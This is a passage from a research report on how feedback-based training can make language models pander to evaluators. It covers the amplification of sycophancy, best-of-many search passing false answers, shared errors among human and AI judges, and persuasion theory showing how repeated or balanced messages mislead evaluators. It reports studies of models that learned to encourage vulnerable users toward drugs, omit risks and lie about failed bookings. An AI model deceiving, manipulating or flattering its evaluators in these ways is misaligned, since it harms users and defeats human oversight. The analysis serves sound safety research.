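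Measured effects of real training are much smaller than those in the two-answer example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against AI judges whose grading instructions each emphasized one of 20 values, such as supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" even told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained other copies of the model against judges that favoured the opposite of each value. The difference in inappropriate agreement between the two groups was 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

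The gap did grow with optimization, as the theory predicts, but 3 points is far less than 73. The theory assumes that training runs to its end point and that the answers differ only in agreement. In practice, developers stop well before that point, and other qualities also affect the score.

The evidence on full-scale training is mixed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, preference training raised one measure of sycophancy by 7.2 points in the model Tülu 3, by 2.2 in OLMo 3 and not at all in SmolLM3. OLMo 3's largest rise, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that rewards answers a computer can verify, where agreeing with someone should earn no reward. On a different test, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training and then stayed up. Because the results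 depend so much on the test, it's hard to say how much of the pandering in a finished model comes from amplification.

### Searching for an answer that passes

So far, false answers have won because evaluators lean towards them. Selecting from many answers can also favor a false one that evaluators would normally reject. Suppose a model writes 100 wrong answers to a question, and an evaluator has an independent 5% chance of approving each by mistake. The chance that the evaluator rejects all 100 is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the chance that it approves at least one is 99.4%, even though its error rate on each answer is still 5%.

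This depends on the attempts being independent. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will reject "Sydney" all 100 times. When a firm belief settles the question, writing more answers doesn't help the model, and the existing-errors argument holds up well. The search helps when approval depends on the details of each answer, as with a long proof or a computer program, where each attempt is another chance for a mistake to go unnoticed.

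It does not follow that the final answer will nearly always be wrong, because correct answers can pass too. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a model that gives correct answers with probability p and a checker that accepts correct answers at a rate τ and wrong ones at a rate f. If the model makes many attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random, the chance that it is correct approaches

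τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

The harder a question is for the model, the less likely it is that an answer the checker accepts is correct. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model gets a question right half the time, an accepted answer has a 95% chance of being correct. That chance falls to 51% if the model is right 5% of the time, and to 17% if it is right 1% of the time. More attempts at the question cannot raise these figures.

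Experiments show this pattern too. For *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-marked mathematics solutions that an automatic checker had passed. The more attempts a model had needed before one passed, the more likely the checker had made a mistake. AI judges given the same task underestimated the problem. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in programs that pass their tests but contain subtle bugs. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to harder tasks, where a pass is more often false. Once the study included a penalty for each false pass, further attempts soon did more harm than good.

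### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to cancel the tilt by subtracting a penalty from the score whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The corrected score is r − λA, and the smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)}

where m₁ is the average multiplier exp(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among corrections. In the two-answer example λ comes to 0.20, exactly the advantage that evaluators gave to agreement, and the model then agrees 20% of the time at any β. Of all the models that pander no more than the starting model, this one is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits of training. The penalty only stops pandering from increasing, though. It does nothing about the 20% that was there at the start.

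To apply it as written, a developer must know which users hold false beliefs, and for many questions that is what evaluators were hired to judge. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, avoided this by penalizing signs of sycophancy in all cases. They trained a small classifier to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity and subtracted the classifier's output from the score. They tested this on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made the model's comments depend more on the user's opinion under the ordinary score and less under the penalized one.

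A poem has no correct review, so that test could not show whether the penalty also discourages agreement with users who are right. Fein and colleagues examined this trade-off with a related method, which removes the direction associated with agreement from a reward model's internal activity. They could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other harm.

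Developers have nevertheless had success with similar penalties. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the main GPT-5 model had a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. However, if a similar grader produced both the training signal and the test results, the figures could leave out any pandering that the grader doesn't recognize.

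Shapira and colleagues see the detector as the main practical difficulty. People often imply their beliefs instead of stating them, and a model can endorse a belief softly, through what it emphasizes. Training against an imperfect detector also rewards the model for agreeing in ways the detector misses. Suppose that in the two-answer example the detector catches 95% of agreeing answers. The other 5% keep their full advantage of 0.20, though they make up only 1% of all the model's answers at first. At β = 20, agreement rises to 48% despite the penalty. At β = 40 it reaches 97%, and the detector misses almost all of it.

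## Errors that many evaluators share

A developer can try to improve the feedback itself, rather than correct the reward afterwards, by asking several evaluators about each answer and training on the majority's choice. If five evaluators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. With nine evaluators, it is right 98% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, adding voters brings the majority's chance of being right closer and closer to 100%. This helps the existing-errors argument. Evaluators may hold many false beliefs, but if each holds different ones, a vote keeps most of them out of the feedback, before a model can learn to pander to them.

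Adding evaluators hurts the developer on a question that most people get wrong. If 60% of people believe a misconception, a majority of a five-person panel will endorse it 68% of the time, and a majority of a 101-person panel about 98% of the time. This is a shared error: many evaluators make it in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it.

Errors can also be partly shared. Suppose each evaluator scores an answer, the error in a single score has variance σ² (a measure of how large the errors typically are), and any two evaluators' errors have correlation ρ. The error in the average of n scores then has variance

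σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Extra evaluators shrink only the second term. If ρ is 0.2, five evaluators reduce the variance to 0.36σ², but no number of them can reduce it below 0.2σ². This makes n correlated evaluators worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The last column below uses the average correlation that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured among AI judges.

| Evaluators | Worth, if ρ = 0 | Worth, if ρ = 0.2 | Worth, if ρ = 0.39 |
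| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

### Evaluators who work under the same conditions

Common misconceptions are the most obvious source of shared error, but evaluators with different beliefs can still make the same mistakes because they do the same job. If they must all reward a supportive tone, or all have two minutes per answer, they will tend to accept the same falsehoods.

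*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that evaluators' state of mind may also affect their preferences. Many work for the same few contractors, on similar schedules, and some read distressing material for hours. Under that strain, they may start to prefer answers that validate a person's feelings immediately and delay any advice. This would be an error only in the wide sense, and a quiz on the evaluators' beliefs would not reveal it. The idea is still a hypothesis, because the paper has no data from evaluators and the public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, which is a different job.

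Their illustrative figures show two separate effects. If 20% of judgements come from strained evaluators, and strain makes an evaluator 15 percentage points more likely to pick the validating answer, support for that answer rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, whether or not the evaluators' errors are correlated. Correlated errors also make the developer overconfident in the result. With 1,000 evaluators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the data are worth about 48 independent judgements. The typical sampling error is then about 7 points, rather than the 1.6 the developer would expect from 1,000 independent judgements, so a 3-point shift is hard to distinguish from sampling error.

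As a remedy, the paper proposes an audit to check whether evaluators' choices drift over a working session or after a run of distressing prompts. A developer could also recruit more varied evaluators. In the data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, evaluators from five countries favoured agreeable answers much less than one company's crowdworkers did, which suggests that this may work. But the two groups also had different tasks and instructions, so variety may not explain the difference.

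### Evaluators who have seen the same wrong answer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when evaluators know an AI model's answer before they check it. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 two-choice questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each choice was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

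Researching GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it on average, even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and had taken this as confirmation. Those who got no other help were right 74% of the time, about what they would have scored by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more than those of the 106 participants in the main study, and two of them beat all 106. Ten people are too few to prove much, but if evaluators follow the same adviser, they will tend to be wrong on the same questions, and a vote among them will repeat most of the adviser's mistakes.

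This result counts against the existing-errors argument. Few participants could have had firm views on Lojban grammar. They came to the task believing, correctly, that GPT-4 is usually right, and that belief led them into new errors after a few paragraphs of text. Recchia and colleagues did choose questions beyond the participants' knowledge, and they say the effect may be weaker among experts, which is probably true. But developers most want AI's help with questions their evaluators can't answer alone.

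Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. The lists didn't help. Participants who received them scored 73%, while the others scored 74%. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The lists also made no clear difference in a later group of participants, who earned a bonus for each correct answer.

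Debate has done somewhat better. The extended version of Recchia and colleagues' (2025) paper describes an earlier experiment in which 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems, half of them after reading AI-written arguments for both answers. Talking to the model typically multiplied the odds people gave its answer by about 5, but by only about 3 among those who had read both arguments. This group was also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the two arguments and 69% without, and the planned test found no significant benefit.

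People who start with the wrong belief seem to gain least from AI debate. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate raised accuracy by 4–10% compared with advice from a single AI. The gain was 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs, but only 4.7% among sceptical judges who had misjudged the claims at first. Debate therefore reduces a shared error among the people who hold it, but falls far short of removing it.

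### Panels of AI judges

AI judges may share errors even when they come from rival companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two large sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second, compared with the 13% and 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. As AI improves, combining several judges may therefore become less useful, even though each judge is more accurate.

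Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade the others' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when it disagreed with them. A model trained on such a judge's verdicts can learn to pander without having to guess what the judge will accept, because its earlier training, which was similar to the judge's, has already given it many of the same wrong answers.

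Kohli measured how shared errors affect a panel's vote. Nine judges from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the panel would have scored about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

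The "right" answer in that test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a judge may have been marked wrong for a reasonable reading of an ambiguous pair. But the result also held on a separate set of comparisons between answers, where the correct choice was more definite. The judges' errors were slightly more correlated there (0.44), and the panel scored 92.7%, below the best judge's 95.5% and well below the 99.5% that a panel of independent judges would have reached.

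*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a specialist field. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

Kohli found that giving more weight to the more accurate judges, or estimating each judge's typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Keeping only the best judge from each company left errors slightly more correlated, and so did asking the judges to reason step by step. Halving the correlation to 0.20 would help more, making the panel equivalent to 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2, but nobody yet knows how to build judges whose errors are so weakly correlated.

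Human evaluators seem to be more varied. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. That estimate is probably too high, because the human majority also set the answer key, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct. Another option is to have AI judges imitate different people. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without personas and 70.1% for human judges.

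### Searching for the error that every judge makes

A shared error is also hard to notice. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that judges' scores alone can never reveal an error that all the judges make. If five judges each give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer might deserve 8, or it might deserve 3 and all five judges overrated it by 5. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the cases apart. Developers often treat disagreement among judges as a warning sign, but the judges don't disagree when they all make the same error.

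Agreement among evaluators is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs of sentences and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous judgments.

Shared errors matter more once a developer selects among many answers, because the search favours whatever the whole panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on the damage. If a developer draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, that score overstates the answer's quality, on average, by at most

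√(2v × ln N)

where v is the variance of the error in the panel's average score. (The result assumes that extreme errors are no more common than in a bell curve, and leaves out any error that raises every answer to a question equally.) Take σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.2 again. With 32 answers, the limit is 2.6 for one judge, 1.6 for five, and 1.2 for an unlimited number. With 4,096 answers, even the unlimited panel's limit rises to 1.8. So a larger panel does protect against search, up to a point, and a longer search wears the protection down.

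Averaging the judges' scores had a small measured benefit. Afrin and Shihab had a small model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Selecting answers by the average score of five judges gave a correct one on 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% for a typical single judge. Averaging also reduced the overstatement by 0.107 on the study's scale. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly did better than a plain average at selecting answers. Only 3% of the model's answers were correct, so the gain could be larger or smaller with a stronger model.

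To find a shared error, a developer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as the result of running a program or checking a sum. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that correlated errors become more dangerous as feedback depends less on such evidence.

### Why a model learns some errors and not others

A model trained on evaluators' judgements learns errors that follow a pattern more easily than random ones. If evaluators favour the truth in 900 of 1,000 comparisons and their 100 mistakes are random, a model that always prefers the truth predicts 900 of the choices. To predict the rest, it would have to memorize 100 separate exceptions, which would not help it with new questions. But if all 100 mistakes occur where a user has stated a wrong opinion, the model can predict them all by adding one short rule, to agree with users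 who state an opinion, and that rule keeps working on new data.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. They argue that a network may therefore ignore scattered mistakes but learn a simple bad habit, such as sycophancy, that explains many of the evaluators' judgements at once. They don't test this explanation directly, but it fits what Friedl and colleagues proved about mistakes that follow a learnable pattern.

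It also fits the evidence from weak-to-strong training, where students avoided some of their weaker teachers' errors. Harris and colleagues point to a result from the original experiments, in which the student recovered more of the truth if it had first trained on unlabelled material related to the task. Presumably this made the correct pattern more familiar to the student, and so easier to learn than the teacher's distorted version.

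This is the best evidence for optimism about shared errors. But the student avoids only some of its teacher's errors, and the rest may be hard to spot. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* that a strong model can become confidently wrong in its teacher's blind spots. High average accuracy would not rule this out.

Harris and colleagues' remedy is to tell the model during training how good its evaluator is. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. The prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was supposed to be, and the researchers rewarded the model for agreeing with wrong answers by an amount that depended on that suggestibility. Afterwards they told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, a level it had never seen in training. It then agreed wrongly 22%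 of the time, compared with 48% for a model trained on the same rewards without the descriptions.

However, three of the nine training runs failed to improve. The method also requires a developer to know and describe how the evaluators go wrong. That may be feasible for a familiar weakness such as suggestibility, but not for a shared error that nobody has noticed.

### Errors that few people hold

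A rare error can also do damage if the model can distinguish the users who hold it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on the approval of simulated users. In one setting, users told the model about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and some approved if it encouraged them. When only 2% of users approved of encouragement, the model still learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice.

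Each user rated their own conversation. Because users' messages indicated which of them seemed dependent on the model, it could learn to answer those users one way and the rest another. If all users had voted together on one way of answering, encouragement would have lost by 98 to 2.

The existing-errors argument is consistent with this case, since the harm stays with the 2% of users who were already inclined to reward bad advice. But the averages that make the argument reassuring also hide that harm. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original. A developer who interviewed 100 random users would have a 13% chance of meeting none of the vulnerable ones.

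The training also produced behavior other than pandering. In another setting, users were undecided about doing something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the risks, which made them much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up was unrealistic, because the simulated users who took the harmful step then had a good experience and rated the model more highly. Since all their users were simulated, the study shows what a model can learn when such users exist, but not how many real people behave this way.

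The remedies tested worked only in part. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in a setting where the model had learned to lie about failed travel bookings, this filter stopped the lies and the model began talking users out of booking instead.

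Separating the person who asks from the person who judges is more promising. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will judge its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. It can exploit only errors that are common among evaluators. The exception is when evaluators chat with the model themselves, as they did for some of Anthropic's data.

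## How far a rational evaluator can be misled, and what removes the limit

The existing-errors argument also claims that it is hard to give evaluators new false beliefs. For one kind of evaluator, this is a theorem. The evaluator must update their beliefs by the rules of probability, and must know how the model's messages come about: how likely each message is if a claim is true, and how likely if it is false. Suppose this evaluator starts out giving a false claim a probability of p. However long the model talks, the chance that it ever raises their confidence in the claim to c is at most

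[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − c) / c]

If the evaluator starts at 5%, a model can bring them to 50% at most 5.3% of the time.

The statistician D. Kerridge published a limit of this kind in 1963, and *Derivation of Kerridge's law* (Fowlie, 2021) proves it in two pages. The application to people who judge AI answers is this report's own calculation, not a result from the literature on AI.

### Evidence as a fair bet

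The proof follows the evaluator's odds. At the start, the odds of the false claim against the truth are p/(1 − p), or 1 to 19 for someone who gives it 5%. Each message then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

(chance of the message if the claim is true) / (chance of the message if the claim is false)

Suppose the model reports a supporting study 60% of the time when a claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false. A report multiplies a rational evaluator's odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the lack of one multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If the claim is false, a report appears 40% of the time, so the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.67, which is 1.

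The average is 1 for any kind of message. The average weights each ratio by the message's chance if the claim is false. That chance cancels the ratio's denominator, leaving the chances if the claim is true, which add up to 1. So if L is the product of all the multipliers so far, its average value after the next message equals its current value. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) uses the same cancellation to prove that a rational observer's odds in favour of a false hypothesis are a martingale.

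A martingale behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. Suppose a gambler starts with £1, never borrows, and will stop on reaching £19. Because the game is fair, their average holding stays at £1. Their chance of reaching £19 is therefore at most 1 in 19, since a higher chance would push the average above £1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result, known as Ville's inequality, in 1939. It says that a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero has at most a 1/b chance of ever reaching b. For the evaluator's confidence to reach c, L must reach b = [c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − p)/p], so the chance of this is at most 1/b, which is the limit above.

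| Starting belief in the falsehood | Chance of ever reaching 50% | Chance of ever reaching 90% | Chance of ever reaching 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | at most 1.0% | at most 0.1% | at most 0.01% |
| 5% | at most 5.3% | at most 0.6% | at most 0.05% |
| 20% | at most 25% | at most 2.8% | at most 0.25% |
| 40% | at most 67% | at most 7.4% | at most 0.7% |

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls Ville's inequality "quite tight" in practice. With the study reports, L moves by factors of 1.5, so it can pass 19 only by jumping from 17.1 to 25.6. The chance that this ever happens is 3.9%, a little below the 5.3% limit. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña and Lv, 2026) gives an exact formula for this gap.

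Persistence doesn't help the model either. If it kept arguing until a rational evaluator gave in, it would usually argue forever. Fowlie contrasts this result with p-values, a common measure of statistical significance. A researcher who checks the p-value after every new observation can keep collecting data until the p-value is as small as they like.

### A judge who knows the prosecutor's method

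A model can mislead an evaluator all the way up to the limit, even when the evaluator knows what the model is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

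The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict 30% if the investigation always revealed the truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to the 30 who are guilty and to 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that 70 are innocent and that a result pointing to guilt is right only half the time. Those odds are just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60.

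The formula gives the same figure. With p at 0.3 and c at 0.5, a prosecutor can win convictions against at most 3/7 of innocent defendants, however they design the investigation. The judge also makes no more mistakes than they would have made with no evidence. Acquitting everyone would have freed 30 guilty people, and now the judge convicts 30 innocent people instead. An honest investigation could have prevented all of these mistakes.

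A judge who thought wrongful convictions much worse than wrongful acquittals would require more certainty. If the judge convicted only at 90% confidence, the prosecutor could get at most 4.8% of innocent defendants convicted, or about 3 of the 70.

Unlike the prosecutor in this example, an AI model can lie about the result. But Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication with the same judge, including those that allow lying, would gain a sender more than their rules do. A judge who knows that the prosecutor might lie will discount the report. Lying would therefore not take a model past the limit if its evaluator fully understood how the model chose what to say.

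Few evaluators understand a model that well. Kamenica (2019), surveying this research, writes that it concerns people who "understand how information is generated". Training can make an evaluator's understanding out of date. Suppose an evaluator has correctly noticed that a model gives detailed citations 20 times as often for true claims as for false ones, and training then teaches the model to give them for every claim. A single answer with citations still multiplies the evaluator's odds that the claim is true by 20, so the model can raise the evaluator's confidence in a false claim from 5% to 51% every time.

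### An evaluator who starts with the wrong belief

A wrong starting belief weakens the limit much less. The proof assumes only that p is what the evaluator believes, so it still holds when p is inaccurate. If the available evidence justifies giving a claim 5% and an evaluator gives it 20%, the maximum chance of bringing them to 50% rises from 5.3% to 25%. An evaluator who already gives the claim 50% has no protection at that level. For rational evaluators, the theorem thus supports a graded version of the existing-errors argument, in which a model can most easily create false confidence in claims that people already half believe.

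*When Several Bayesians Agree* sets out conditions under which an investigator cannot design an experiment that is certain to make a hypothesis look less likely. It extends this result to an onlooker who starts with a different belief but agrees with the investigator about how the data arise.

A wrong starting belief, however, removes the guarantee about the total number of errors. Suppose the judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty when the real figure is 5%, and the prosecutor uses the same investigation as before. Out of 1,000 defendants, the investigation points to all 50 guilty ones and 407 of the 950 innocent ones, and the judge convicts them all. The prosecutor still can't get more than 3/7 of the innocent convicted, but the judge makes 407 mistakes, compared with only 50 if the judge had ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone.

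Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, studied such disagreements in general. They assume that both sides know how the evidence comes about and that neither has ruled out any possibility in advance. Then the evaluator's belief after any piece of evidence can be calculated from the sender's with a fixed formula. In the example, the judge's odds of guilt start out 8.1 times as high as the true odds and stay 8.1 times as high whatever the investigation finds, so the judge's error doesn't grow. When the investigation points to guilt, the judge reaches 50%, while someone who started with the accurate figure would reach 11%. Alonso and Câmara conclude that disagreement doesn't give a sender "more ways" to persuade.

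It can still increase what the sender gains from persuasion. Alonso and Câmara show that if there are only two possibilities and the sender's aims are sufficiently opposed to the evaluator's, the sender cannot gain by providing evidence, whatever the two sides believe. With three or more possibilities, the sender can almost always gain something under fairly mild conditions.

In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new policy. The policy's value is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat puts in effort equal to the value they expect. The bureaucrat gives these values probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, and so expects 1.7. The politician gives them probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, and so expects 1.1.

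Although the bureaucrat is already too enthusiastic, the politician can still gain by running a test that reveals only whether the value is 1.5. If it isn't, the bureaucrat's estimate rises to 1.83, because they still think 2 is far more likely than 1. If it is, their estimate falls to 1.5. The politician expects the favourable result 90% of the time, which makes the average effort 1.8. If the politician's probabilities are right, a truthful test makes an overconfident person more overconfident on average. But no test could raise the average effort above 1.8, whereas a sender with complete control over the bureaucrat's beliefs could raise it to 2.

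A wrong belief can protect an evaluator. *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2025) describes a company that cares only whether a project is profitable and takes advice from a consultant who cares only whether it is sustainable. Sustainable projects are profitable more often than unsustainable ones, but the company thinks the two qualities are unrelated. To persuade it, the consultant must make the advice more informative about profit. The company then makes the right decision 75.8% of the time, compared with 70% if it had understood the connection. With other figures, the same mistake leaves the company worse off.

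### An evaluator who counts the same evidence twice

An evaluator can understand each message on its own and still combine them wrongly. One such error is correlation neglect, which means treating related messages as independent. If ten websites repeat one news agency's report, a reader who makes this error counts ten pieces of evidence.

Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) prove in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* that ignoring the correlation between messages can remove the limit. In their model, a sender designs a set of messages. The evaluator knows exactly how reliable each message is, but multiplies their likelihood ratios as if the messages were independent. With enough messages, the sender can bring the evaluator as close as it likes to any belief it chooses, with probability approaching 100%. It can choose a different belief for each state of the world, so that the evaluator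 is wrong whatever the truth is.

When the sender always wants the same belief, it only has to repeat itself. To take an evaluator from 5% to 50%, a single message needs a likelihood ratio of 19, and a message that strong can appear at most one time in 19 when the claim is false. Ten copies of a message with a ratio of 1.34 also multiply to 19. But a message this weak can appear 74% of the time when the claim is false, and because the ten are copies, they all appear together. In general, m copies succeed with probability

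[p / (1 − p)]^(1/m)

which for a starting belief of 5% is 23% with two copies, 55% with five and 97% with 100. The evaluator is no longer watching a fair game. With ten copies, the product of the multipliers averages about 14 when the claim is false, not 1.

In Levy and colleagues' main example, the sender has a harder task. Two possibilities are equally likely, and the evaluator accepts one only when at least two-thirds sure of it. The sender wants the evaluator to accept the wrong one, whichever that is.

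A sender with one message does best when it is right two-thirds of the time, which misleads the evaluator the other third. With two copies of a message, each can be less reliable, right 59% of the time, and the evaluator is misled 41% of the time. More copies would raise that rate, but never above 50%, because the evaluator knows how reliable each message is, and a message that points to one possibility must appear more often when that possibility is true.

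To go further, the sender makes the messages disagree. Suppose the evaluator believes, correctly, that each of three messages is right two-thirds of the time. Half the time, the sender has all three support the truth. The other half, two support the falsehood and one supports the truth, so each message is still right two-thirds of the time overall. When the messages split, the evaluator lets one on each side cancel out and follows the remaining one, which makes them two-thirds sure of the falsehood. So they are misled half the time. An evaluator who knew how the sender had arranged the messages would never be misled, because the minority is always right in a split.

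With ten messages, each right 60% of the time, the sender makes six support the falsehood and four support the truth in two-thirds of cases. In the remaining third, the sender makes all ten support the truth. The last row of the table extends this design to 100 messages.

| Messages | Each message is right | When the sender misleads | Evaluator misled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% of the time | the message is false | 33% of the time |
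| 2 | 59% | both are false | 41% |
| 3 | 67% | 2 false, 1 true | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 6 false, 4 true | 67% |
| 100 | 53% | 53 false, 47 true | 89% |

As the number of messages grows without limit, the chance of misleading the evaluator approaches 100%, even though each message then carries almost no information. Checking the messages one at a time would reveal nothing wrong, because each is exactly as reliable as the evaluator thinks. The sender deceives the evaluator through the way it combines them. Researchers have also explored this weakness in simulations with a chatbot that states only truths.

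Levy and colleagues call their analysis a worst case. In it, the sender can commit in advance to any design and use as many messages as it needs, and the evaluator never suspects that the messages are connected. An AI model comes closer to some of these conditions than a human persuader, because training gives it settled habits and it can write as many arguments as anyone will read. But nobody has shown that training on approval produces such carefully balanced messages. A model could learn plain repetition just because answers with many supporting points win more approval, so repetition is a more realistic danger.

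The repetition can also come from several models. An evaluator who gets the same answer from three AI assistants may take this as three confirmations, but Kim and colleagues found that models that are wrong often give the same wrong answer.

### How much people double-count

Real people fall between the rational evaluator and the worst case. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) gave people reports that partly repeated one another and scored how far their estimates double-counted the shared information, from 0 if they fully allowed for the overlap to 1 if they ignored it. The median was 0.68 among 47 people who saw overlapping reports, compared with 0.05 among 47 who saw independent ones. With higher stakes, the median was still 0.65, but it was 0.39 in a robustness check and zero when the researchers made the task simple. People also differed a great deal.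 Levy and colleagues cite other experiments with similar results, including some on financial decisions.

An evaluator who only partly neglects the overlap between messages can still be misled. If someone discounts repeated messages as the median of 0.68 implies, ten copies count as about seven independent messages, and a model could raise their confidence in a claim from 5% to 50% in 66% of cases. The figure would be 74% for someone who ignored the overlap completely, and 52% at a value of 0.39. These figures are rough because the experiment measured numerical estimates, not confidence in a claim. But as long as an evaluator gives each extra copy some fixed weight, enough copies will convince them.

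False beliefs and faulty reasoning therefore set very different limits on how far a model can mislead someone. For example, one evaluator might reason perfectly but wrongly give a false claim a 20% probability, while another correctly gives it 5% but counts every copy of a message as new evidence. A model that can send ten copies could bring the first evaluator to 50% at most 25% of the time, and the second 74% of the time. The second would still score better on a quiz about their beliefs, because their only error is in how they weigh evidence, which is an error only in the wide sense.

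Teaching the facts also helps the perfect reasoner more than the double-counter. Lowering the perfect reasoner's belief from 20% to 5% reduces the limit from 25% to 5.3%, but when the double-counter's belief is lowered from 5% to 1%, a model can still succeed 63% of the time.

An evaluator who double-counts evidence needs help with reasoning instead. Enke and Zimmermann found that most participants had the skills to get the right answer but approached the problem in the wrong way, and that drawing their attention to the overlap between reports changed their beliefs considerably. But those participants had the information they needed to work out which reports overlapped. An evaluator reading ten supporting points in an AI model's answer often can't tell whether they all go back to the same study.

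## Misleading evaluators by choosing among true statements

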